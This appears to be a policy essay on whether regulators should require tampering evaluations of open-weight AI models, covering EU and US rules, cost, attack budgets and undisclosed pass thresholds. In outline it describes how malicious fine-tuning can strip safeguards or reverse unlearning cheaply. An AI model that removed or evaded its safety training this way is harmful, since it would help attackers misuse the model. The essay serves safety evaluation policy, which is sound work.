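Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It describes appropriate access as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but does not define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose that these three descriptions correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. Under their interpretation, a company could meet the lowest standard without letting an evaluator fine-tune the model.

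In 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government encourage independent or government audits of powerful models, and require them where it has the authority. The second draft of guidance on misuse from NIST, the federal standards agency, calls for separate evaluations in each field of risk and attention to the risk that a release adds, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The government's newer voluntary review of models before release apparently leaves out open-weight models, for which tampering is the most direct threat. MacCarthy (2026) objects to this omission in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

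Casper and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute included tampering evaluations in its 2025 overview of safeguards for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a non-binding research agenda from an international group of researchers, concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

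Delay makes these gaps more serious. In July 2026 the UK institute estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For the first nine months of 2025, it had estimated a lag of six to ten months.

### Objections to requiring these tests

Tampering tests can be expensive. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, which few small developers could match. But the short fine-tuning runs that reverse unlearning cost less than a dollar on small models, and toolkits such as TamperBench save developers from writing each attack themselves. The amount of testing can also depend on the risk. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that surpass the best closed models and simplified evaluation for those well below them. EU law already requires regulators to weigh the burden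 of a measure against its purpose. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary of work its chief executive co-wrote, describes a three-step test that would apply this principle to evaluations. The burden includes development effort and disruption as well as computing. A few cheap fine-tuning runs would be easier to justify under this test than a reinforcement-learning campaign on every release.

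The tests can also create new risks. A model trained to be as harmful as possible would be more dangerous than the original if it leaked, and a description of the training could help an attacker. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned weights private and published only an outline of the method. This reduces the danger but makes the work hard to check, which is one reason to involve a reviewer like METR.

There is no agreed attack budget either, so two developers can run very different tests and both report that their models passed. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of a model developer. A test could report a result for each group, but one professional team can publish an altered model that anyone can then run. For an open release, the relevant budget is therefore that of the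 strongest group likely to share its work. OpenAI's budget was high, but METR noted that its review did not consider a better-funded company, such as a biology start-up, retraining the model extensively and publishing the result.

The least satisfactory part of the process is how developers judge the results. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and a model belongs in the green zone only if the risk from altered versions is also acceptable. They recommend weighing several factors together to set the thresholds. Some judgement is unavoidable, but if the thresholds are private, outsiders can't tell whether a developer moved them after seeing the score. METR suggests giving the thresholds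 to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation and updating them at regular intervals.

Comparing a new model with those already available can also miss a gradual rise in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the added danger from a release its marginal risk. If each of ten releases scores two points above the best existing open-weight model, each adds little, but the last is 20 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

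For closed models, fine-tuning can also overstate what users could extract with prompts, so a threshold designed for open weights would be too strict. For either kind of model, a score on biology questions doesn't measure the probability of an attack. Guerra points out that someone with the information would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it, and that researchers find it very hard to test how much a model would help with the whole process.
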